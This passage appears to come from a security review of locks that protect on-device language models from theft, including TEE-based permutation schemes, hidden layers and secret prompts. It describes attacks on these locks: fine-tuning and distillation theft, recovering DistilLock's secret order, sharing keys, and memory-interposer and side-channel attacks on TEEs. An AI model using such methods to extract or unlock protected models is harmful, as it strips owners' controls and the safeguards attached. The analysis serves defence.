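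Huang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a simplified, infinitely deep transformer. If an early layer is slightly wrong, the later layers compound the error until every token's row of numbers is a multiple of the same row, which leaves little to tell the tokens apart. Real models have a limited number of layers, so the experiments are better evidence. In Llama2-7B, hiding any layer up to about the fourteenth protected the model well. In Phi-2, only the first position worked well, and in OPT-350M, a much smaller model, the middle layers were the best to hide. Their system, SOLID, therefore estimates how many of the first layers to hide in each model by measuring how badly the model predicts text with random numbers in those layers.

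These results are hard to reconcile with CoreGuard's. In the CoreGuard paper, hiding the first layer of LLaMA3-8B still let the attacker reach 47.8% on GSM8k, close to the 53.1% reached without protection. That attacker trained the model on correct answers to one task and tested it on the same task, whereas Huang and colleagues' attacker trained on general questions and tried to copy everything the model could do. This probably explains part of the difference, but a score of zero after 500,000 questions is still surprising. An owner would be unwise to rely on a single hidden layer until someone has explained that score.

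The random starting point also matters. Fine-tuning changes a public model only slightly, so a thief attacking a private, fine-tuned version could use the public model's first layer in place of the missing one and would have much less to relearn.

With a permutation lock, the worry is that an authorised device can supply training data for an attack. In CoreGuard's tests, the attacker had at most the full training set for his task, which for GSM8k is about 7,500 problems. Someone with an authorised device can use it to generate as many more examples as he has time for, then retrain the locked half on them. The CoreGuard paper excludes attacks based on legitimate queries, so its tests don't cover retraining on examples generated this way.

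### A lock on distillation itself

Mohanty and colleagues designed DistilLock for customers who want to distil a proprietary model into a small one for their own task without sending private data to a server. DistilLock allows this on a device with a trusted execution environment (TEE) and is meant to prevent it anywhere else.

It is a permutation lock much like CoreGuard's, except that the TEE acts at the start, where the model looks up a row of numbers for each token. Every later layer is locked, and the final scores come out in their normal order. In experiments, student models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters improved when they learned from an authorised teacher. When the teacher ran without authorisation, its scores were random and the students' accuracy collapsed.

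Mohanty and colleagues also ran the usual fine-tuning attack on four models and eight tasks, with 1,000 training examples per task. With DistilLock, the attacker's accuracy was 0.98 times the black-box baseline. It was 1.09 times the baseline with the first layer hidden, 1.41 times with the last layer hidden and 1.69 times with no protection. The TEE did 0.44% of the arithmetic for a three-billion-parameter model and 1.11% for a model half that size.

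Those figures are good, but an attack with 1,000 examples is weak against a lock that starts at the beginning of the model. In CoreGuard's tests with full training sets, placing the authorisation near either end of the model made theft easier because the attacker had little to relearn.

DistilLock's equations also suggest a simpler attack. The owner shuffles the rows of the look-up table but leaves the numbers within each row in their normal order. The TEE then sends the GPU the current token's row with its numbers in the secret order. If the table contains (2, 5, 1) and the TEE sends (1, 2, 5), an observer can see how the numbers moved. Real rows have thousands of numbers, some of them equal, but comparing the rows for several tokens should reveal the order. CoreGuard avoids this by keeping the features inside the TEE until they are in the secret order. DistilLock's security analysis relies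 on the number of possible orders, which doesn't protect against an observer who can work out the order from the rows.

Even a perfect version of the lock would still let authorised users distil the model, since it is designed to allow this. The result is an ordinary student model with no lock.

### Passing on the key

What an authorised user can give away depends on the kind of key. The published tests of these locks concentrate on accuracy and speed, so this comparison follows from their designs:

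| Key | What the user can pass on | What the recipient gets | How the owner could end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret prompt | A few words | Full use of any copy of the model | Issue a new version; old copies still work |
| Withheld weights | A file | The complete model, with no lock left | Issue a new version; old copies still work |
| Secret inside a TEE | The device, or remote access to it | Only as many answers as the device can produce | Make the TEE require regular renewal |

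Changing a secret prompt, as in ModelLock, means retraining the model, and nobody can recall the copies that already respond to the old prompt. Identity Lock is an exception because the provider keeps the weights and can replace the model or cancel the user's account.

Withheld weights are less convenient to share, since the key for a large model may be hundreds of megabytes. But the recipient needs the file only once. After he restores the weights, later changes to the key don't affect him.

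A TEE is much better in this respect because the user never learns the secret. He can still connect his device to the internet and let other people send it questions, but one device can serve only a few people at a time, which limits the damage. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe similar sharing of hosted models, where teams of developers share premium subscriptions.

Revoking a user's access is difficult in TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard because the TEE never has to contact the owner. The owner would have to add an expiring licence, which the device would have to go online periodically to renew. This would make the model less useful offline, and offline use was one of the reasons for putting it on the device.

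The lock also works only while the permutation stays secret. Giving each customer a different permutation doesn't limit the damage from a leak, because anyone who learns one can put the weights back in order and share an unlocked model that runs without any permutation.

### When the trusted hardware leaks

Every lock that uses a TEE depends on the chip maker's promise that secrets inside the TEE stay secret, and research in 2025 and 2026 has shown that promise to be less reliable for servers. Three attacks from 2025 (WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail) use an interposer, a device that sits between a computer's memory and its processor. The TEE.fail interposer cost under $1,000 to build.

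*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from such attacks, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. If a location can hold only "yes" or "no", an observer who has worked out which result means "yes" can recognise it whenever it reappears there. With enough observations, the observer can build a dictionary matching encrypted results to their contents and read secrets without learning the encryption key.

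The first two attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5, and therefore on Intel's and AMD's latest server TEEs. SecurityWeek (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that it also breaks attestation, the proof that a TEE is genuine, for Nvidia's confidential GPUs. An attacker who can forge this proof may trick an owner into sending the secret to an ordinary computer instead of a TEE.

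AMD and Intel replied that they do not promise to prevent physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it has no plans to provide mitigations, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position. The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model is broader and includes some monitoring of the connections between chips, which is roughly what the TEE.fail attack does. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, and noted that software countermeasures are likely to be expensive.

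The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but much less reassuring for a model lock, where the suspected thief has physical control of the machine.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. It runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor, then extracts the root secret behind the key that the chip uses to prove it is genuine.

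These results all concern server hardware. Phones don't have memory slots for an interposer, so the attacks don't show that TrustZone on a phone leaks. On personal computers, the consumer version of Intel SGX resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write, but according to *TEE Anchor*, Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The CoreGuard paper gives SGX as a typical TEE for such devices, so a lock for new personal computers would need something else.

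Li and colleagues argue that CoreGuard can be combined with existing defences against side channels, because its TEE performs only simple operations such as addition and reordering. That simplicity helps, but a program that reorders a list in the obvious way reads memory in the secret order, so anyone who can see which addresses it reads may learn the permutation directly. Reading every position each time can hide the pattern, but it makes the step slower.

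An attacker also has very little to extract from CoreGuard, whose main permutation fits in about 6 KB. By contrast, an attacker who breaks into a TEE that runs a whole model still has to extract gigabytes of weights.

### What authorised users can ask

A lock controls where a model runs, and nothing in the authorisation step depends on whether a request is harmless.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed research on attacks and defences for on-device models. They found that about a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model behave wrongly. None of the defence papers addressed these attacks.

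An authorised user may also be able to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that SOLID doesn't stop this attack, known as membership inference. It matters most for models trained on private medical or financial records, the kind of model CoreGuard's designers most want to protect.

Copying makes misuse harder to control. Huang and colleagues point out that attackers can search a copy for weaknesses and exploit them in related models they can only query. Anthropic warns that developers who distil a model can copy its abilities without building matching safeguards.
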